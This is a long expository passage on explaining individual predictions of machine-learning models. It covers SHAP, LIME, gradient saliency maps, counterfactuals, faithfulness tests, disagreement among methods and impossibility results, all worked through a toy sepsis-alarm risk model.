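There are also several ways to switch off part of a case. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, applied LIME to language models that return probabilities instead of text, and some of the inputs were short descriptions of emergency patients. Deleting a word keeps the remaining text fairly natural. Replacing it with a placeholder preserves the positions of the other words, but the placeholder was not in the model's original training data.

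### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 result on how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's score and a reference score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had explained individual classifications in this way before SHAP.

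The calculation of Shapley values starts from the reference case, puts in the patient's actual findings one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so the method averages each finding's changes over every possible order.

The reference is a patient with none of the three findings, whose risk is 0.1. Whichever of A and B is added second raises the risk by 0.6, and the one added first contributes nothing. Each comes second in three of the six possible orders, so A and B get 0.3 each. C adds 0.2 in every order. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the reference risk of 0.1 and the risk of 0.9 with all three findings.

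In general, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values is v(S). The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the sets without B contribute nothing. The set {B} contributes 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.1 and the set {B, C} contributes 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, which again makes 0.3.

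Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, this is the only additive attribution with three properties. The values add up to the model's output, a missing input gets a value of zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's value does not fall. This theorem is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it does not determine which v to use.

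The number of combinations doubles with every added input and passes a quadrillion at 50 inputs, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Kernel SHAP does this with the same kind of regression as LIME, but with weights that force the surrogate to match the model for both the patient and the reference case. On the toy model it gives 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C, which correctly gives the patient 0.9 but is off by 0.3 for someone with high lactate alone. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates the values exactly in a reasonable time.

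Most models cannot run with an input missing, so something has to take its place, and this choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose that half of the hospital's past patients had high lactate and half had low blood pressure, independently of each other. Suppose also that staff used the portable machine for every patient with low blood pressure and for nobody else. The same score of 0.9 then has at least four explanations:

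| What the patient is compared with | Starting risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with none of the findings | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A patient with high lactate only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Past patients, ignoring links between inputs | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Past patients, using links between inputs | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every row adds up to 0.9. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar two-input product and conclude that such answers are all valid, because each is based on a different comparison. A doctor who reads "lactate: 0" off the second row could easily think the model ignores lactate.

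Researchers disagree about the methods in the last two rows. The method in the third row fills in missing values regardless of the patient's other findings, so it runs the model on patients who have low blood pressure but no portable X-ray, although no such patient exists in the records. The method in the fourth row avoids such patients by using what the known findings imply about the missing ones. But B and C always occur together in these records, so this method cannot tell them apart and gives them equal credit, even though the model treats them very differently. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as in the fourth row, then simplified the calculation by assuming that inputs are independent. Kernel SHAP still makes that assumption by default. Some researchers recommend the third row's approach for nearly all purposes, while others reject it for risk management because it creates unrealistic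 cases.

The choice of reference can hide most of an input's effect from someone who wants to question the score. If the reference is an average patient and links between inputs are ignored, the portable machine's value is 0.2 × (1 − p), where p is the share of past patients who had a portable X-ray. On a ward where nine in ten had one, the explanation shows a value of 0.02, although the model still adds 0.2 to the score of every patient who had one.

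SHAP values for real patients look much like the toy example. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* describes an intensive care patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.84. SHAP attributed 0.31 of this to a high ratio of two blood proteins and some of the rest to a raised lactate level.

### Saliency maps and other gradient methods

Gradient methods measure how the score responds to very small changes in the input. This makes little sense for yes/no findings, but suits images, where each pixel can become slightly lighter or darker. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the idea to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. A saliency map reuses the calculation that adjusts the weights in training, but holds the weights fixed and finds how the score S would change with each pixel of the image I. The value at row i and column j is

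M(i, j) = max over color channels c of |∂S ÷ ∂I(i, j, c)|

The whole map takes a single backward pass through the network, so it needs very little computation, but it requires access to the network's internals. Bright areas are where a tiny change would move the score most. Because the formula takes absolute values, a doctor can't tell from a bright patch over the left lung whether it raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk.

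The gradient can also be close to zero for something that matters a great deal. If a shadow on the lung is so large that the score has leveled off, making it slightly fainter changes nothing, although removing it would. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which deals with this by starting from a baseline image x′ and adding up the gradients on the way to the actual image x:

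IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

The values add up to the difference between the scores of the two images. As with SHAP, the user has to choose the baseline. A common choice is an all-black image, but the first factor is then zero for any black pixel, however the model uses it. Air-filled lungs normally look dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline would tend to understate their contribution.

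Two other variants are common. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image, which removes some of the speckle. Grad-CAM, from 2016, works on one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels and produces a coarse heat map of the regions that favored a given answer. Such methods require many settings. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses 64 noisy copies with a chosen noise level for SmoothGrad, and an all-zero baseline with 64 steps for Integrated Gradients. These settings were chosen by looking at representative examples. This avoids tuning the methods to the measures later used to score them, but people who choose by eye may well prefer maps that look plausible.

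### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. In their standard example, an applicant learns that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have granted it if their income had been £45,000.

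The method searches for an altered input x′ that gives the desired score y′ while staying as close as possible to the real input x. It looks for the x′ that minimizes

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

and increases λ until the score is near enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies in the data. This form of distance favors solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to communicate.

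The choice of distance strongly affects the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When the distance ignored how much each input varies, the method lowered the grade average to −1.6, which is impossible, and barely changed the exam score. When the distance was adjusted for that variation, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

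On the toy model, distance is just the number of changed findings, and there are two equally close counterfactuals:

- If your lactate had not been high, your risk would have been 0.3 and there would have been no alarm.
- If your blood pressure had not been low, your risk would have been 0.3 and there would have been no alarm.

A program that shows only one of the two counterfactuals leaves the patient unaware of the other. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several. They started their search from different random points, which produced different solutions that can serve as a varied set.

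Neither statement mentions the portable machine, because the risk without it is 0.7, still above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, a fixed scanner would also have canceled the alarm, giving a third counterfactual. So an input can affect the score without appearing in any of the closest counterfactuals. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students included changing their race to white, which showed that race affected their predictions. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

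Counterfactuals describe the model, not the patient's body. A drug that lowered the patient's lactate might also change the blood pressure, but the method treats the inputs as if they varied independently. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly because counterfactuals can be used to find errors in the data, and such errors can reasonably be treated as independent. Finding errors may be the best use of counterfactuals on the ward. Either counterfactual identifies a single reading that, if it was wrong, caused the alarm, so the patient can reasonably ask a nurse to take the blood pressure again.

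Researchers can make counterfactuals for images too. *RoentMod* describes a system that adds signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. If a model's predicted probability of another disease then rises, the model may be relying on a shortcut.

### Which methods people use in 2026

Feature attribution is the most popular kind of explanation. In a survey of researchers and practitioners reported in *Position* (2026), 70.6% used it, naming 16 different techniques, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. People who find explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, so the survey could overstate how widely such methods are used. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method called DiCE among the methods in common use.

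In medicine, the choice of explanation method depends mostly on the type of data. In *Explainable AI in healthcare*, Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies published between 2020 and 2025. SHAP appeared in 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11, with some studies using more than one. SHAP and LIME were common for records and measurements, and heat maps for images. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* also found a preference for heat maps, with Grad-CAM accounting for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method and SHAP for six. According to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers keep returning to the same few methods because they are popular, not because anyone has compared them systematically.

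Many hospital record systems can now show a risk score with an explanation for the individual patient, as *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* notes. Research papers often don't explain individual predictions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported explanations, most often with SHAP. These studies usually ranked the inputs by importance across all patients. Our patient could learn from such a ranking that lactate generally affects the model's scores, but not whether it affected their own.

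### The question about the portable machine

Any doctor would mention high lactate and low blood pressure, but an attribution of 0.2 to the type of X-ray machine is surprising. If the attribution is faithful to the model, the patient can ask the doctor a question they had no reason to ask before: "Why does it matter which machine took my X-ray?"

Real models pick up such differences. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that networks could tell with 100% accuracy whether one hospital's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and their patients had very different rates of pneumonia, so a network could use the machine as a clue to the disease. The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they inspected the images by eye.

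An attribution can reveal this kind of problem much sooner. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-back messages, which gave no sign of a problem, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

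Like the overnight blood test, the portable X-ray machine may be a rough sign of illness, because staff often use it for patients too ill to leave their beds. If this patient had a bedside X-ray only because the radiology department was busy, the doctor has good reason to discount the 0.2 and can run the model again with a fixed scanner entered instead. The risk falls to 0.7, which is still above the threshold, so the case for moving the patient now depends on the lactate and the blood pressure, both of which the doctor knows how to assess.

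## Checking an explanation against the model

The question about the portable machine is worth asking only if the attribution is faithful, meaning that the machine actually adds 0.2 to the score. Neither the patient nor the doctor can tell this by reading the explanation. Someone who can run the model on altered inputs, such as an engineer at the company or a hospital statistician, can compare the explanation with what the model does. The simplest checks change the patient's record and rerun the model. Others scramble the model or use a second explanation method.

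### Removing the stated reasons, and keeping only them

If lactate was important, the score should fall when the engineer takes it out of the record. Comprehensiveness measures that fall. If the stated reasons are enough to support the output, the score should stay high when the model receives nothing else, and sufficiency measures how far it drops. For a model score s, a case x and a set R of inputs that the explanation calls important,

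comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as faithful. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low figure means that the reasons do suffice.

The toy model, risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × A × B + 0.2 × C, gives our patient a risk of 0.9, because the patient has high lactate (A), low blood pressure (B) and a portable X-ray (C). In this example, we remove a finding by entering it as absent.

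| Stated reasons | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An explanation that cites only lactate scores better on comprehensiveness than one that cites only the machine (0.6 against 0.2), but worse on sufficiency (0.8 against 0.6, where lower is better). Removing lactate loses the 0.6 that comes from its combination with low blood pressure, yet lactate on its own adds nothing. The two measures also conflict for explanations with two reasons. "Lactate and machine" scores better than "lactate and blood pressure" on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

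Removing inputs can also miss a reason completely. Delaunay describes two clinical warning signs, either of which is enough for a model to classify a patient as needing immediate care. If a patient has both, removing one doesn't change the classification, so an engineer who removes one input at a time would conclude that neither sign matters. Keeping only one of them would show that it is enough.

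An altered record may also be unlike any in the training data. For example, the engineer might remove low blood pressure but leave the portable X-ray that always went with it. If the score then changes, it may be partly because the record is unusual. The engineer could instead delete blood pressure from the training data and retrain, but this produces a different model. The new model could use the portable X-ray in place of blood pressure and predict every past patient's outcome equally well. The engineer might then conclude that blood pressure was unimportant, although the original model relied on it heavily.

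### Comparing predicted and actual changes

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the list of important inputs. An attribution also gives each input a number, and infidelity tests those numbers. The engineer makes many small or large changes to the record, uses the attribution to predict how much the score will drop each time, and compares the prediction with the actual drop:

infidelity(φ) = average over changes I of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

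The vector I lists the amount subtracted from each input. The product φ · I multiplies each amount by that input's attribution and adds the results, which gives the predicted drop. Lower infidelity is better.

With a reference patient who has none of the findings, SHAP gives the toy patient's three findings 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. An alternative explanation could give each finding the drop caused by removing it alone, which is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. If the engineer removes findings one at a time, the alternative predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while SHAP's is 0.06. If the engineer removes two at a time, SHAP's infidelity is still 0.06, but the alternative's rises to 0.12, because it predicts a drop of 1.2 when lactate and blood pressure are both removed and the actual drop is 0.6. Which explanation scores better therefore depends on the changes the engineer chooses, even with the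 same model, patient and formula.

### Why the tests disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of the three measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four inputs and three explanations of one output, and each explanation scores best on a different measure. Adding an input never lowers this model's output, so the conflict doesn't depend on the model behaving erratically.

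They then rewrite eight published measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the real one, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. Some measures test whether attributions predict changes in the score. Others test whether the score changes when the inputs named in the explanation are altered, or whether it stays about the same when only the other inputs are. Even measures of the same kind can differ, for example in how many of the top-ranked inputs they remove. For text, some versions average over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

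Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement arises because researchers share a general idea of faithfulness, accuracy about the model's behavior, but fill in its details differently. They reject the views that researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness or are measuring one agreed quantity with different errors. An explanation can only be accurate or inaccurate if it makes a definite claim, and a list of important inputs doesn't specify one. "High lactate" on the hospital's screen could mean that the score depends on lactate, which is true for our patient, or that lactate is enough to produce the score, which is false.

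This account fits the toy model well, and it implies that more careful measurement will not make the tests agree. Someone has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean. Shanklin and colleagues suggest three kinds of grounds for that decision: the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules on what an organization must disclose, and the purpose of the disclosure. A patient who suspects a laboratory error wants to know how the score would change if the lactate reading were wrong, which is a question about removal. A doctor who wonders whether the two findings on the screen alone would justify the alarm needs the sufficiency test. In the toy model, the two findings would be enough, because a patient with only high lactate and low blood pressure has a risk of 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5.

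These grounds narrow the choice but don't always settle it. Shanklin and colleagues applied them to credit denial notices and found good reasons for one kind of reference case, but conflicting reasons about how to treat joint effects. When the choice remains open, a company could run all eight measures and publish the most flattering one. Naming the measure and the reason for choosing it before running the test would prevent that.

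Engineers can partly avoid the problem by testing an explanation method on cases where they already know the right answer. Delaunay planted rules in 86 test cases for models that return probabilities, so a correct explanation had to recover the rule. When either trigger in a pair was enough to satisfy the rule, SHAP values computed from probabilities recovered the pair in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases. SHAP values computed from log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), recovered it in 89.3% to 100%. Once one trigger has pushed a probability close to 1, a second can barely raise it, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. A hospital could ask its supplier for a similar test, but planted rules are simpler than what a model learns from patient records, so passing the test does not guarantee a faithful explanation of a real score.

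### Randomizing the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. On the toy model, swapping the numbers 0.6 and 0.2 changes the SHAP values from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. A list of warning signs copied from a medical textbook might look sensible, but it would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely used network for recognizing objects in photographs. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. In the data test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and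 trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images because it has learned nothing about what the images show. If a method produces much the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one, the maps cannot explain how images relate to their labels or, in the paper's example, how CT scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The maps from both failed methods barely changed even when all the weights were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in an image without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a map would show a doctor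 crisp outlines of the ribs and heart, which the doctor could easily mistake for the model's reasons.

After several steps of randomization, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their values remained similar. But the signs of the values became random as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the map no longer indicated which pixels had raised the score and which had lowered it. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

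*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the tasks were designed so that the relevant object was known. Its 2018 failure is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it first seemed, although it still shows how little people can learn from a map's appearance.

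Researchers still use the parameter test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees." The test cannot support that conclusion, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also give a completely different map when the weights changed. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a method on the task in question, but passing it only shows that the map depends on the weights in some way.

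### Comparing several methods

Data scientists often run more than one explanation method and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top inputs, ranked the inputs in a different order, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare attribution values, because the methods use different scales.

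Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement among six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on news articles, photographs and two sets of tabular records. They ran the sampling-based methods until extra samples hardly changed the results, so random noise cannot account for much of the disagreement. One model used seven inputs to classify criminal defendants as being at high or low risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs by importance were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. For the news classifier, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

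Some explanation methods agreed closely on photographs, while others hardly agreed at all. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of a photograph, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Much of this disagreement is between methods that measure different things. In the tabular data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed well, as did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by its input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. In a linear model, for example, an input's gradient is its coefficient, which is the same for every patient. Integrated Gradients multiplies that coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the baseline. If the baseline is an average patient, someone with an average pulse gets zero for pulse, however large its coefficient. Both figures are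 correct, but an advisee who saw them side by side without the definitions would think one had to be wrong.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and the method that multiplies gradient by input only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, and would have rejected the strange but faithful one about the overnight blood test. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

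Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, unless the methods are independent in the way Goldman requires of second opinions. Two methods that use the same gradients, or fill in missing inputs in the same way, tend to make the same mistakes. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, with a setting that controls how much. An advisee who sees two methods agree on such a model learns something about its training, but not whether either explanation is faithful.

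Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared the agreement between explanation methods with measured effects in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small classifier to judge from these features whether a film review was positive, and explained its outputs with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Then they changed the features one at a time inside the language model and measured how much each change shifted the odds of the next word being "wonderful" rather than "awful".

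Across 116 features, the three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. None of the methods reliably predicted whether increasing a feature made "wonderful" more or less likely. A company that reported only the agreement between methods would have made the explanations look far more reliable than they were.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they instead deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, it did so 52% of the time. If the same is true of medical models, explanations may be particularly poor at showing when a score is high because a reassuring sign is missing.

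The study used one small model and one task. Its attributions explained the classifier, but the effects were measured in the language model, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two. The low correlations are therefore limited evidence about how accurately SHAP explains the classifier. Agreement between methods still isn't a reliable test, because three methods can agree about the classifier and mislead someone who wants to know about the language model.

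### What an attribution cannot reveal about nearby cases

People often misread a positive attribution as meaning that the score would rise if the input rose. Suppose a model uses only body temperature, and its risk score is 0.1 at 37°C but rises to 0.5 at both 34°C and 40°C. If the average score among past patients is 0.2, SHAP gives temperature +0.3 for a patient at either 34°C or 40°C. But a slightly higher temperature would lower the colder patient's score and raise the feverish patient's, so nobody could tell from the attribution which way the score would move.

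*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average reference score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, every input gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

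The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the reference includes values outside that range.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the patient with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls as the input increases slightly. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rises" when it does, and specificity the probability of answering "falls" when it does, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

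specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit. The proof keeps the model fixed near the patient and changes it further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. A model whose score rises with the input near the patient can therefore have the same attribution as one whose score falls. The same reasoning applies to other pairs of behaviors, such as a score that responds to an input and one that doesn't.

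This is a worst-case result, and real models are not designed to produce it, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors in less contrived cases. They show that for a very simple family of one-input curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction 25% to 50% of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case, whether used to judge if raising an input would raise the output or if the output was sensitive to the input. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images. The networks were small and the datasets were standard research ones, so the exact performance on a modern hospital model could differ.

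The theorem concerns using SHAP values to infer what would happen if an input changed. SHAP is complete and linear, and its values correctly describe how a patient's score differs from the reference. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that the theorem proves no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore too broad. The theorem also doesn't cover the toy model, whose inputs are only yes or no.

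Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the exact question one cares about and running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, the model has ten inputs and its output can't change faster than its inputs do. It takes about 20,000 runs to have a better than 90% chance of detecting whether changes of up to 5% in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. For a single input, their formula gives a 92% chance after only five runs. Checking one suspicious entry in a patient's record therefore takes few runs, but searching every combination of entries quickly becomes impractical.

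Other impossibility results concern inputs that carry the same information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving the whole group a single value. A hospital could report one figure for lactate and blood pressure together instead of arbitrarily dividing their joint effect of 0.6.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Here a complete ranking is one that puts every pair of inputs in order. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which holds when models that fit the data about equally well rely on different inputs. The hospital's records provide an example. Because low blood pressure and a portable X-ray always occurred together, the model

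risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × A × C + 0.2 × B

gives every past patient the same score as the original. A faithful ranking must put blood pressure above the machine for the original model and below it for this one. A stable ranking would have to be the same for both. So if the company retrains its model, the patient's score might stay at 0.9 while the main reasons on the screen change, and both explanations could be faithful.

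### What the patient can check without the model

The patient can't run any of these tests, but can check whether the starting risk and the SHAP values on the screen add up to the score. If they don't, the screen may have left out some inputs, and the patient can ask which. A correct total is only weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the values add up to the score whichever patients the method used for comparison.

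It is more useful to ask what the explanation assumes. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures and disagreements to five choices that researchers often leave unstated, though not every method involves all five.

| Choice | A question the patient could ask |
|---|---|
| Value function | What did the method put in place of a missing finding? |
| Reference | Which patient or patients does it compare me with? |
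| Path | Which imaginary cases did it pass through between the reference and me? |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered records did it count as similar to mine? |
| Conservation rule | What did it share out as it worked back through the network's layers? |

Few doctors could answer all of these questions on the spot, but the company's documentation should contain the answers. The question about the reference probably matters most at the bedside, because a value of 0.3 can't be interpreted without knowing the reference. Studying a heat map more closely won't answer these questions, and heat maps from a randomized network can look just as convincing.

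The patient can also ask the doctor to change one entry and rerun the score, which requires no access to the model's weights. In the toy example, entering a normal lactate value lowers the patient's score from 0.9 to 0.3, twice the drop one might expect from lactate's SHAP value of 0.3. SHAP assigns the other half of the drop to blood pressure, but the patient probably cares more about whether the alarm would have gone off without the abnormal lactate reading, which the rerun shows.

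Beyond a few reruns, the patient depends on tests that other people ran. The doctor can ask the company which faithfulness test it ran on the current version of the model, why it chose that test, and whether it chose the test before seeing the results. If the company answers only that two explanation methods agreed, the doctor can also ask whether anyone changed the inputs and checked what happened to the score.

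## How an approximate explanation misleads, and what an exact one leaves untested

A company that tested its explanations honestly would probably report that they match the model well but not perfectly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody can do better. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model itself, making the original unnecessary. Anything simpler must differ from the model on some inputs. Rudin concludes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" and that people should avoid opaque models with explanations attached when the stakes are high.

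### What Rudin's dilemma proves

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, and the dilemma holds for surrogates. A complete list of a large network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can follow it, and a surrogate short enough to follow will get some cases wrong.

Other explanations avoid the dilemma because they don't try to cover every case. "If your lactate had not been high, your risk would have been 0.3" is exactly true of the toy model, but nobody could rebuild the model from it. A surrogate that is wrong in some cases may also still be right about the patient who is asking.

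Rudin answers that the patient can't tell. If a surrogate agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a patient who doesn't know which group they are in can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Anyone who can run both programs can partly remedy this by checking whether they give that patient the same output. The 90% figure can also be misleading. On a ward where the model raises an alarm for one patient in ten, a surrogate that never predicted an alarm would still agree with the model 90% of the time.

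A surrogate can match the model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that their model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Because of that correlation, a surrogate that uses race could closely imitate a program that never receives race as an input.

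Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would improve on the hospital's screen. "Patients with readings like yours tend to get high scores" is a weaker claim than "your score is high because of these readings", and it would prompt a careful patient to ask what the model did in their own case.

### Two misreadings of the toy model

The toy model shows how far agreement and reasons can come apart. Its formula is

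risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × A × B + 0.2 × C

where A is high lactate, B is low blood pressure and C is a portable X-ray, and the alarm goes off above 0.5. When LIME gives all eight possible cases equal weight, its surrogate is −0.05 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C. This comes to 0.55 or 0.75 for patients with both high lactate and low blood pressure, and to 0.45 or less for everyone else. It therefore predicts the alarm correctly in all eight cases, and the company could truthfully advertise 100% agreement.

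A doctor who read the coefficients would still conclude that high lactate adds 0.3 to the risk by itself, when in the model it adds nothing unless blood pressure is also low. If the next patient has high lactate and normal blood pressure, the doctor might expect the score to fall when the lactate does, but it won't. The perfect agreement also depends on the threshold. If the hospital lowered it to 0.4, the surrogate would predict alarms for patients with a portable X-ray and only one of the other two findings, because it scores them at 0.45. The model scores them at 0.3 and would not raise an alarm.

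SHAP's values invite a different mistake. Compared with someone who has none of the findings, our patient gets bars of 0.3 for lactate, 0.3 for blood pressure and 0.2 for the machine. Suppose that a rival company sells a purely additive model:

risk = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C

The rival model also gives our patient a risk of 0.9, and SHAP draws the same three bars for it. But if the patient's blood pressure were normal, the rival model would give 0.6, which would still set off the alarm, and the hospital's model would give 0.3, which would not. Both sets of bars are correct, but they are identical for two models that give different answers, so nobody can use them to answer "What if my blood pressure were normal?"

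The rival's formula is also the surrogate that Kernel SHAP fits to the hospital's model, so one table can compare what our patient would learn from each formula.

| Our patient's question | Hospital's model | LIME surrogate | Additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is my risk? | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| What if I'd had a fixed scanner? | 0.7, alarm | 0.55, alarm | 0.7, alarm |
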